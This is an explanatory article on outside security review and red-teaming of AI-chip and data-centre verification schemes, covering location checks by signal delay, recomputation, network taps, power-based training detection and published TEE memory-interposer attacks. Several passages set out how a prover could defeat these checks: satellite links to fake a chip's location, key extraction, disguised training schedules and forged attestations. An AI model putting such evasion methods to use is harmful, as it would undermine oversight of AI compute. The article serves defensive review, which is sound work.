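# Outside security review and red-teaming of AI verification proposals

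## What is being reviewed, and what an outside review consists of

A verification proposal is a design that lets one party check another's claims about its AI chips, data centres or models. Export-control agencies want such designs to find out where restricted chips end up. States that agree to limit some kind of AI development would want them to check that the others are complying. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier, terms they took from computer security. Either may be a state, and Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements would make every member both prover and verifier.

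In an outside review, people who did not work on a design try to defeat it, ideally before anyone relies on it. Baker and colleagues write that many AI verification technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Outsiders have attacked very few complete AI verification systems, so most knowledge about such reviews comes from systems with similar parts.

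### Three claims and the parts behind them

One example is the claim that a particular chip is in a particular country. Each advanced AI chip carries a unique secret key, which it can use to produce a remote attestation, a signed statement of which device it is and what software it runs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how to turn this into a location check. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several landmarks narrows the area.

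Checking a chip's location this way is cheap by the standards of the chip industry. Avellar and Grunewald give under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, though Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites the same study for a total below $1 million over several years. The timing locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the key cannot leave it. Someone who controls the network path can distort the delay, and someone who takes over a landmark can falsify the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a chip registry and denser landmark networks near high-risk countries as remedies. They also note that the check works only when a chip is running and online, so it does not cover shipping and storage. The check is an example of a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function built into or attached to a chip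 or server to report or restrict how it is used. The Chip Security Act, a bill that cleared a US House committee in March 2026, would require such a mechanism for location on exported AI chips.

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, and training means making or changing a model. The claim that a cluster ran only inference is harder to verify, because the verifier needs evidence that the declared work was what the prover said it was, and separate evidence that the cluster did no other work.

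Recomputation provides evidence about the declared work. The prover keeps records, the verifier picks a random sample, and separate machines rerun that sample to see whether they get the same outputs. Rounding differences between machines have made the outputs hard to compare. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed experimentally that outputs on NVIDIA hardware can match to the last bit, provided that the software avoids one class of operation (floating-point atomic functions) and the prover records details such as the chip model. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would then be enough to do the checking, however large the prover's operation, because *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the fraction of records that are false. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting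 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks expose misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96% confidence. The formula applies only to work that appears in the records.

To detect work that the prover left out, designers use instruments outside the chips, such as network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every link between the data centre and the outside world. The taps would compute a hash of the traffic's contents, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data. The verifier would keep the hashes and could later demand the matching data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. Secret training could still take place inside the cluster, but the taps are meant to prevent its results from leaving unnoticed over those cables.

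Power measurement detects AI training from changes in a facility's power draw. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a method that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data from a meter that takes two or more readings a second, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

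A third claim is that the model now serving users is the one that passed its evaluations. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* includes this among its example claims (Amodo is an engineering firm with its own recomputation pilot, so it has a stake in the field). The check relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. A verifier could hash the model at evaluation time and later ask for an attestation that a TEE on the serving machine has loaded a model with the same hash. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines the TEE with recomputation: the provider records hashes of intermediate results, and the client reruns chosen blocks of the computation inside a TEE. Matching hashes show that nobody altered the record, and numerical agreement within a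 tolerance shows that the computation was correct.

These parts are of little use if the prover can open them undetected. Many proposals therefore include tamper-evident enclosures, on which physical interference leaves a mark that an inspector can find. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors routinely examine a random sample of these enclosures.

### An attacker who owns the building

A threat model states who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what they want. Verification treats the machine's owner, called the prover, as the possible attacker, whereas most computer security protects the owner from intruders. The prover decides who enters the building and can spend months taking apart hardware it has lawfully bought. Kimpson and colleagues assume an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification, and who controls everything on the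 far side of the meter.

NVIDIA designed the protections on its H100, a widely used AI chip, for cloud companies that rent one machine to several tenants, rather than for AI verification. According to an earlier RAND report quoted by Ansari, these protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Ansari sorts attackers by their resources. Commercial actors would mostly look for flaws in software and licensing. Well-funded non-state groups could physically attack selected devices. States have specialised chip laboratories, but even they could not economically open and alter thousands of chips one by one. They would do better to corrupt the design or the production line, so that a whole run of chips has the same hidden flaw. Ansari concludes that designers should follow the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections and aim for tamper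 evidence rather than a device that nobody can open. That seems right on cost, but it depends on inspectors finding signs of tampering inside a building that the prover runs.

A current US criminal case shows how that can go wrong. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. Dummy servers with serial-number labels allegedly stood in for machines that had already left, and Fortune (2026) reported that the same dummies allegedly fooled US Department of Commerce auditors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. If the allegations are true, the scheme defeated the check without any attack on a chip, because the inspectors relied on what they could see. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check credentials, test whether the equipment works and, if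 time allows, request an attestation from a powered-on chip.

The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier, since a tap or sensor could be a spying device. Harack and colleagues treat this tension between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. To address it, Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters, which let the prover read every hash sent to the verifier and confirm that nothing else is sent with it. Reviewers of such a design have to attack it both as a prover trying to cheat and as a verifier trying to steal information.

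### Why the designers cannot do it alone

Designers attack their own work and learn from it. Kimpson and colleagues found that changing the training schedule, without slowing training, hid 88% of five-minute windows from simpler detectors. Their own detector withstood seven of the eight disguises they tried. The eighth, in its strongest form, hid training in up to 73% of windows, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also raised the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

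Those numbers are useful, but they cover only eight disguises, which the researchers thought of themselves and tested separately. The tests used simulated power readings and left out tampering with the meter and any energy store large enough to flatten the load completely. The paper acknowledges these limits, which are reasonable for a first study, but an operator with a year and an engineering staff would start by looking for a disguise the researchers hadn't tested. An earlier result that the paper cites suggests how much disguises could reduce accuracy. A method that used the chips' own telemetry identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but with only 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest workloads once they were disguised.

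Teams can also miss weaknesses in how their designs depend on each other. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody else watches the building for hidden links and that recomputation works. Recomputation needs complete records, which the taps are meant to provide. The power meter needs a seal that holds. Each assumption is reasonable for a team building one component, but a prover can choose where to cheat, and Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is therefore about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest component. An outsider who reviews the whole system is more likely to find that component, because their job includes checking what each part assumes about the others.

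Finding flaws late is also expensive. Manufacturers can repair some firmware, but flaws in the silicon usually remain for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Red-teaming a system and red-teaming a model

A red team is a group asked to attack a system as a real adversary would. At AI companies, red teams try to draw harmful answers out of a model, mostly by writing prompts. A red team for a verification system instead tries to get a false claim accepted or a true one rejected, or to extract secrets through the monitoring equipment. Its members need to know about chips, networks, power measurement, seals and access to buildings. The AI model may behave perfectly during such an attack. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regulator that has a perfect set of model tests but might still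 be unable to run them confidentially, or might not know about a hidden model that needed testing.

### Five kinds of review

Reviews differ in what reviewers are given and what they produce. An adversarial design review needs only documents: reviewers read the specification and threat model, look for ways to defeat the design, and list possible attacks and unsupported assumptions. Baker and colleagues used a milder approach, interviewing 18 experts and asking them to point out errors and omissions. Reviewers can rarely establish from documents alone whether an attack would work on a real device or what it would cost.

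Unsolicited attack research is done by researchers whom nobody hired. They obtain the product themselves, often by buying it, and the maker does not choose the question they investigate. They usually publish a paper with a working demonstration, often after coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker first and wait an agreed time before publishing. Because they pick targets that interest them, the absence of a paper about a product is weak evidence that it is sound.

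Commissioned auditors and red teams work under contract, and the client can give them source code, design files and sample hardware, and let them question its engineers. An audit searches a defined scope for flaws, while a red team pursues an attacker's goal, such as getting a false location accepted. The client receives a report and often decides whether anyone else may read it. Hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely engage leading research laboratories for such reviews.

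In an open challenge, an organiser publicly invites people to attack a stated target under set rules for a prize. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Entrants may have little to work with beyond the target and the rules. If no valid entries arrive, the organiser can't easily tell whether anyone competent tried.

In a trial on running equipment, the reviewers act as the prover on real racks, as in the testbed that the startup Lucid Computing operates with a government-funded red team. Such a trial can measure detection and false-alarm rates and reveal faults that come from installation and daily use.

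How much of a design exists decides which of these an organisation can use:

| Kind of review | Document | Prototype | Product | Installed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial design review | Best fit | Useful before testing | Useful if the maker shares the design | Useful for planning a trial |
| Unsolicited attack research | Possible if the design is public | Rare, as outsiders cannot get one | Best fit | Rare, as outsiders cannot get in |
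| Commissioned audit or red team | Specification only | Good fit | Best fit | Possible with the operator's consent |
| Open challenge or bounty | Only for a narrow, well-defined puzzle | Possible if the organiser supplies the target | Best fit | Difficult to open to the public |
| Trial on running equipment | Not possible | Small scale, in a laboratory | Good fit on a test rack | Best fit |

The same technology can be ready for one use and not for another. Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: speculative, requires R&D, near-term and currently deployable. Remote attestation is graded near-term where it builds on commercial TEEs, but as requiring R&D where it has to withstand a state with physical access. A TEE that is already a product for cloud customers is therefore closer to a prototype for treaty verification, and a clean audit done for the cloud market may have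 left the building's owner out of its threat model.

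## Design reviews on paper

Experts have examined several AI verification proposals on paper, at a workshop, in interviews and in response to open calls for criticism. The designers took part each time, so these reviews were partly self-criticism.

### A workshop on four mechanisms

In August 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, brought together researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The paper has ten authors, who thank ten other participants by name. Six were university staff in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands, and the other four worked on AI policy, governance or safety. None of the ten listed a chip company as an employer. Two had a stake in the designs, Kulp as first author of the RAND study that proposed two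 of the mechanisms, and Petrie as the author of a detailed design for one of those two.

The group examined signed reports of what a chip has been doing, limits on how many chips can work together, location checks, and licences that a chip needs to keep running. For each mechanism, it listed possible attacks and open research questions.

Licensing shows how much a review can settle on paper. A licence lets a chip do a set amount of work, after which the owner must get another. An owner could cheat by forging a licence, reusing an old one, or sharing one among many chips. To guard against forgery in Petrie's design, the licence provider signs every licence, and the chip checks the signature against a key in memory that nobody can alter. Licences also carry rising serial numbers to guard against reuse, and each names the chip it is for to guard against sharing.

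O'Gara and colleagues write that the chip could reject any licence number lower than the last one it used. Taken literally, that rule lets the chip accept the last licence a second time, because its number is equal, not lower. This is probably loose wording rather than a flaw in the design, but an engineer could build it as written, and a reviewer can catch it from this short description alone. The remaining attacks are mostly physical. An owner might tamper with the meter that counts the work, disable the part that slows an unlicensed chip, or cut the power to interfere with the mechanism. A reviewer can't tell from the text how hard these attacks are on a real chip.

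The group's most useful finding about cluster limits is that a prover may be able to evade them by altering far fewer devices than it has chips. Suppose a rule limits clusters to 1,000 chips, and a prover has ten such clusters. Each cluster could train a copy of the same model and exchange averaged updates with the others through a few altered devices. The prover might then need to alter only about ten devices, so a designer who assumed it had to alter all 10,000 would overestimate the number by a factor of about a thousand.

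Several of the open questions apply to all four mechanisms. The group wanted rigorous tests of how well existing TEEs, counters and secure memories withstand attacks by their owners. Most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so their enclosures must let heat out without letting an attacker in. False alarms are also a problem in large clusters. If each chip's tamper sensor gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day.

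Testing any of this on real AI chips may be difficult without help from the companies that design them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure. Such tests would provide evidence about a protection method but not about a particular product. They also recommend defences that check one another, so that an attacker cannot take the system apart and study each piece separately. This would hinder outside reviewers too, so a designer who uses such defences should give reviewers the documentation that an attacker lacks.

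### Requirements that pull against each other

Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a more ambitious design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in *Part II* of a series that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. A "guarantee processor" monitors an AI chip's work and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the equipment from its owner. Everyone involved could inspect the design, and a set group of parties would have to approve any change to the rules.

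Petrie and Aarne set 25 requirements for the system. For example, it must resist physical attack, contain no backdoors, let third parties verify its integrity, and be cheap, reliable and ready for large-scale use by 2027. With a list like this, reviewers can check each requirement and then look for pairs that conflict.

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip makes it harder for the owner to disconnect, but deep integration also makes it harder for outsiders to inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest a separate block on the chip with a published design. They roughly estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware, the version they consider most secure, would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer had started when the study came out in April 2025, its chips would have displaced the others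 around the end of 2028 at the earliest, after the designers' deadline.

Adding the processor to existing machines would be faster, but the owner could separate it from the AI chip more easily, and the supply chain would need extra protection. An added device might read the AI chip's memory through a standard expansion slot. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to fake what the device reads, and that NVIDIA's current confidential-computing mode blocks this kind of access. They leave both as engineering problems, and solving the second would probably need NVIDIA's cooperation.

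They also explain why the same enclosure can be good enough for one claim and not for another. If the prover only makes claims about past work, tamper evidence is enough. For a promise about future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker gets through, because an owner who no longer minds getting caught could otherwise break it open and keep using the chip.

### Inviting criticism from readers

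Baker and colleagues published their study as a RAND working paper, before formal peer review, and invited comments on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Inviting comments this way takes almost no money or effort, but nobody is obliged to respond, so a lack of comments is as hard to interpret as an open challenge that gets no entries.

The RAND team also attacked the mechanisms themselves and rated each for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, set-up speed and cost. They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they had identified, but those answers still have to be turned into working devices. They expect that provers will be able to get around the technical methods until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially. They list red-teaming of developed proposals as an open need, and suggest that companies, intelligence agencies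 or entrants in a contest held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could do it.

Their framework can also serve as a checklist. A verifier has to establish that the declared work was what the prover said it was, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A reviewer can ask which of the four a proposal covers and who is supposed to cover the rest. Baker and colleagues treat a regime as only as strong as its weakest part, but they caution that a prover could also commit several small violations that add up. If one check can miss 5% of a prover's computing power and another can miss a different 5%, the prover may have 10% to use in secret.

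Another design, a system for rival states, also drew an objection about hidden data centres. Its designer posted a working draft and asked readers to find flaws on paper before anyone looked for them in a laboratory. Like the system that Cankaya and colleagues proposed, this one relies on network taps that hash the traffic. Neither state has to trust the other's chips, because each compares the other's outputs with its own.

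One commenter replied that the two states would still need a trusted way to track chips, since a government and its companies could together build data centres without the verifier knowing. The designer agreed and called the problem very important, but treated it as out of scope because the solutions seemed more political than technical. This is reasonable as long as the designer narrows the claim accordingly. The system could then support claims about the data centres on an agreed list, but it could not show that the list was complete.

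The draft also assumes an attacker who wants to stay hidden, which makes the defender's job easier. If each attempt to cheat has a 20% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of ten independent attempts is 89%. The designer acknowledges that an attacker could rehearse in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the methods that worked. The chance of detecting each attempt might then fall to almost zero. The designer replies that the attacker would have to defeat every layer at once on each attempt. That helps only if the layers fail for different reasons, which reviewers would have to check.

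### How to carry out a review

These examples suggest a procedure that a small group can follow with the specification and some time from the designers.

1. **State the claim.** Write a sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "this chip was outside country X at noon on 3 March". "The system verifies location" is too vague to attack. Decide as well what the verifier will do if the check fails or gives no answer.

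2. **List every assumption.** Write down everything that has to be true for the evidence to support the claim. Include matters that the designers left to somebody else, such as the accuracy of a chip registry or the honesty of a guard. The assumptions that nobody thought worth writing down are often the easiest to break.

3. **Ask who could make each one false.** The owner is the obvious suspect, but a supplier, a network operator, an inspector or the verifier might also be able to. O’Gara and colleagues borrow a useful scale from earlier work. Some attackers spend little and greatly fear discovery, some spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and others spend very heavily and don't care who notices. Tamper evidence may deter the first two but does little against the third.

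4. **Estimate the cost.** Separate the cost of developing an attack from the cost of repeating it on each further chip. An attack on *n* chips costs *F* + *nk*, where *F* is the development cost and *k* is the cost per chip. Record the access, skill and time that it needs too.

5. **Record the findings.** For each one, name the broken assumption, the class of weakness, the access and cost involved, and a possible remedy. Note whether somebody has demonstrated the attack on similar equipment or whether the reviewers only believe it would work. Keep working details out of the version that circulates widely.

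6. **Revise and repeat.** The designers change the specification, and the reviewers start again from the claim, because remedies bring assumptions of their own. Numbering the licences, for example, stops an owner from using an old one again only if the chip remembers the last number after a power cut.

The review can stop when a full round produces no new objections, or when the remaining questions need hardware to answer.

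### A worked example: locating a chip by delay

Suppose the claim is that a chip is outside a restricted country. The chip is supposed to be in a data centre 200 kilometres from a landmark server, and the restricted country is 1,200 kilometres from that server at its nearest point. The chip takes half a millisecond to sign its reply to the server's challenge. The figures in this example are invented, apart from the physics and the price of a chip.

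A designer might calculate the distance limit from the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 kilometres a second, rather than in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time then corresponds to a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A chip in the restricted country would need at least 12 milliseconds to reply over fibre, so the designer would accept any reply that arrives sooner.

That rule assumes that the signal travelled through fibre, but the owner chooses the connection. O'Gara and colleagues point out that satellite links or private lines could make a chip look nearer than it is. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light does in fibre. If the owner moved the chip just over the border and connected it through a satellite 550 kilometres up, midway along the route, the signal's round trip would take about 11.1 milliseconds. Signing would bring the total to 11.6 milliseconds,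 ignoring delays in the satellite's electronics. The server would place the chip within 1,160 kilometres and wrongly accept it.

Using the speed of light in a vacuum fixes the problem. Each millisecond then allows for 150 kilometres, and the limit falls from 12 milliseconds to 8.

A designer can make a larger mistake by treating a typical delay as a physical limit. Some location methods convert delay into distance using measurements of ordinary internet traffic, which takes indirect routes and waits in queues. Suppose ordinary traffic in the region covers 60 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time. An owner who rented a direct private fibre line from the restricted country could return a reply in 12.5 milliseconds, and the server would estimate the distance at 750 kilometres when it was really 1,200. The method may be accurate for honest users, but this owner has a reason to pay for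 an unusually fast connection.

The stricter rule costs more to operate because the verifier would need more landmarks, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend near high-risk countries. At 60 kilometres per millisecond, and with half a millisecond for signing, an honest chip meets the 8-millisecond limit only within about 450 kilometres of a landmark. The chip in the example would reply in about 3.8 milliseconds, which places it within 575 kilometres, so it passes. A chip 700 kilometres away would fail even if it were where it should be. Subtracting the signing time would relax the rule a little, but if the owner found a way to sign faster, the server could underestimate the distance by up to 75 kilometres.

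The owner can easily delay a chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The verifier can therefore treat a slow reply as unresolved and, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, assume the worst. A landmark inside the restricted country cannot prove that a chip is elsewhere, because a nearby chip could delay its reply.

Congestion slows honest replies too, so the server should try repeatedly and keep the fastest result. If only one honest reply in ten beats the limit, 50 independent attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Repetition doesn't help a chip in the restricted country, because the chip's signals can never arrive in time. Data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security need another method.

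The reviewers' record might look like this:

| Assumption | Who could make it false | What they would need | Remedy or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal beats the speed in the formula | Owner | A satellite or private line | Use the speed of light in a vacuum and add landmarks |
| The owner cannot predict the challenge | Owner | A flaw in how the server picks challenges | Use a new random challenge every time |
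| Landmark clocks and positions are correct | Intruder or landmark host | Control of a server or its clock | Use several landmarks with different hosts |
| Slow replies never count in the owner's favour | Owner | Added delay, which is nearly free | Treat the case as unresolved and inspect |
| The registry matches each key to the right chip | Owner, reseller or supplier | A false registry entry | Compare entries with factory records |
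| The key cannot leave the chip | Owner with a laboratory | Not known from the documents | Attack real chips |

The last row is decisive because the timing locates the key rather than the chip. If the owner copied the key to another machine near the landmark, additional landmarks would accurately locate that machine instead of the chip.

The cost of extracting keys from each chip matters most here. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million learning to extract keys and then $2,000 on each chip. Cheating on 10,000 chips would cost $21 million, or 7% of the $300 million that the chips cost at $30,000 each. If extraction took $20,000 per chip, cheating would cost $201 million, and many smugglers would look for a cheaper way. The review can show that the proposal depends on the extraction cost per chip, but it can't determine that cost. Researchers have already published attacks on attestation keys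 in commercial processors, so the designers should not assume that the cost is high.

A design can also be correct on paper and still fail in a device. Secure Boot, a common protection, lets a chip run only firmware with the manufacturer's signature. A reviewer who reads the specification will find the signature check in the right place. Petrie and Aarne describe physical attacks that disturb the power supply so that the check passes when it should fail. Whether such an attack works depends on the chip's circuits and on any protection the manufacturer has added. Mathematical proofs can rule out some known classes of attack on small components, but a proof applies to a model of the component, and the manufacturer might build something slightly different.

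A paper review is therefore more conclusive when it finds an error than when it finds none. The error in the fibre-speed rule can be confirmed by arithmetic, without a laboratory test. A review that finds no errors shows only that its reviewers could not break the design as described.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been debating location checks without such a test to refer to. When lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, they said the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

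Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November. He recalled that NVIDIA's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Both sides have a stake, since Foster wants his bill to pass and the association's members would have to comply with it.

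The objection that a verification proposal is infeasible is separate from the objection that it is untested, and the first has become harder to maintain. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

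Those figures are good evidence that chips can report their location at scale when customers cooperate, but they are little evidence of whether a customer could fake it. In these accounts, neither side cited a public test in which outsiders had tried to do so. The "untested" objection therefore still stands for faked locations, though it applies equally to the tool that NVIDIA has now chosen to require.

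The riskiest assumptions can be tested without full-scale validation, which is impossible before any deployment because it requires deployed chips. A laboratory can attack key storage with a handful of purchased chips, and a regional network of landmarks would be enough to measure how well timing works near a particular border. Only measuring the rate of false alarms and the daily burden on customers requires a large fleet, which NVIDIA already has.

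The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method open. The version that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical measures such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The Secretary of Commerce would have a year after enactment to require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The bill qualifies this with "to the maximum extent practicable" and limits the choice to techniques feasible on the date of enactment.

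The clause requires the Secretary to consult the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. It does not mention independent security researchers or an attack test, though the Energy and Defense departments could supply expertise, and the clause does not prevent Commerce from hiring outsiders. It also does not specify what kind of attacker the verification must be reliable against, so a mechanism that works against a careless reseller could satisfy one reading of "reliable" and fail badly against a state.

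Rehman's own criticism shows how little a useful paper review can require. Rehman claims no legal experience and had only the text of the bill. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The allegations in the Supermicro case suggest that this concern is plausible. The problem is also easy to fix, either in the bill or in the rules that Commerce writes afterwards.

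The other permitted methods need the same scrutiny. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists site inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals that a chip sends when it connects. MIT Technology Review judged the signals hardest to evade, and in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found that they were also the cheapest option. That ranking seems right as long as the keys stay in the chips. If extracting them were cheap, a well-run surprise inspection might be the better check.

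The Act would help officials find diverted chips but not switch them off. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. That resembles the licensing mechanism from the 2024 workshop, so the mechanism's open questions about meters and secure memory would then matter in practice.

The Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, included the Chip Security Act by 11 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the negotiations as saying that House and Senate leaders then agreed to keep it in the final version with minimal changes, and that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave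 it on 3 December. As of 4 December, Congress had neither released the final text nor voted on it, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the committee's deadline survives, Commerce will have until about December 2027 to impose a mechanism, which is enough time to review the candidates on paper and have a laboratory attack the key storage of chips already on sale.

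## Attacks published by researchers nobody hired

The location example left open how much it costs to extract a key from a chip. University researchers have measured something close to this for the processors in ordinary servers. They attacked commercial TEEs that cloud companies offer to customers. Many verification proposals would rely on the same products, although the research had nothing to do with AI verification.

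### Getting at a server's memory

Most of this research concerns three TEE products. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. All three produce attestations and encrypt the data that the processor keeps in the server's memory modules.

Researchers published four attacks on that memory in 2025 and 2026. Each requires control of the server's software and physical access to fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A prover already has both, which an intruder would struggle to get.

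| Attack and team | Products | Class of weakness | Equipment | Attestation forged? | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025): Georgia Tech, Purdue | SGX with older DDR4 memory | Predictable encryption | Under $1,000 | Yes | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025): KU Leuven, Birmingham | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Redirected memory addresses | Under $50 | The method can reach SGX attestation keys | Out of scope |
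| TEE.fail (2025): Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with current DDR5 memory | Predictable encryption | Under $1,000 | Yes, on SGX and TDX | Out of scope |
| DDRop (2026): KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham, Google | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | No check that data is current | $159 in parts | Yes, on TDX | Out of scope |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the memory connection of a TEE that used under $1,000 of equipment, including second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. An earlier paper on the same connection, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues), put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs used to argue that such attacks needed a specialist laboratory.

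Their attack exploits encryption that always produces the same output for the same data in the same location, so an observer can work out the data. The team recovered a key used to authenticate the processor from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a valid attestation for any software, even on a machine with no protection.

In the result that matters most for AI verification, Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run AI workloads outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's check. They had to break only the processor beside the AI chip. That processor is supposed to show that the chip and the software belong to the same protected machine, and a verifier depends on that link to know whether a serving machine has loaded the evaluated model. On AMD's processors, the team extracted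 a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, which is a failure of secrecy rather than of attestation.

The attack is also fast. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on the Ethereum research forum, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap. (Its author works for Ritual, a company that relies on TEEs.) *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), on Schneier on Security, quotes a report that gives three minutes for TEE.fail. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If the verifier expected a different identity from each server, one person taking 15 minutes per server could extract all the keys in about 313 hours, or eight working weeks. That leaves out the skill needed and the disruption to the cluster, but it suggests that the effort per machine would not deter a state. It doesn't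 settle how much effort it would take to extract a key from an AI chip.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the four, exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee. The processor can tell that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only read memory traffic and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The DDRop interposer runs at full speed, takes minutes to install and can make the processor accept old data as new. On TDX, the researchers got their own virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one. The effect on AMD's product was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

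The $159 covers only parts, not assembly or research. But the team released its board designs and software, so later attackers can skip much of the research. In the design review's cost formula, *F* + *nk*, this lowers the development cost *F* for them.

### What the makers had excluded

Intel and AMD did not regard these attacks as flaws in their products. Replying to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cited a 2021 document that had already described the limits of its memory encryption. Against someone with physical access, the encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore planned no CVE, the public catalogue number that security staff use to track a known flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for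 planning no fix, and both companies repeated it for DDRop.

The exclusion makes sense for the cloud market. As Chuang and colleagues explain, Intel gave up stronger memory protection when it moved SGX from personal computers to servers, which let it raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to the terabyte that large AI models need. Physical security also protects cloud customers. The Ethereum essay describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and a stranger with an interposer would have to get past all of them. In a verification regime, however, the operator who employs those guards is the prover, and the guards would keep inspectors away from anyone fitting an interposer.

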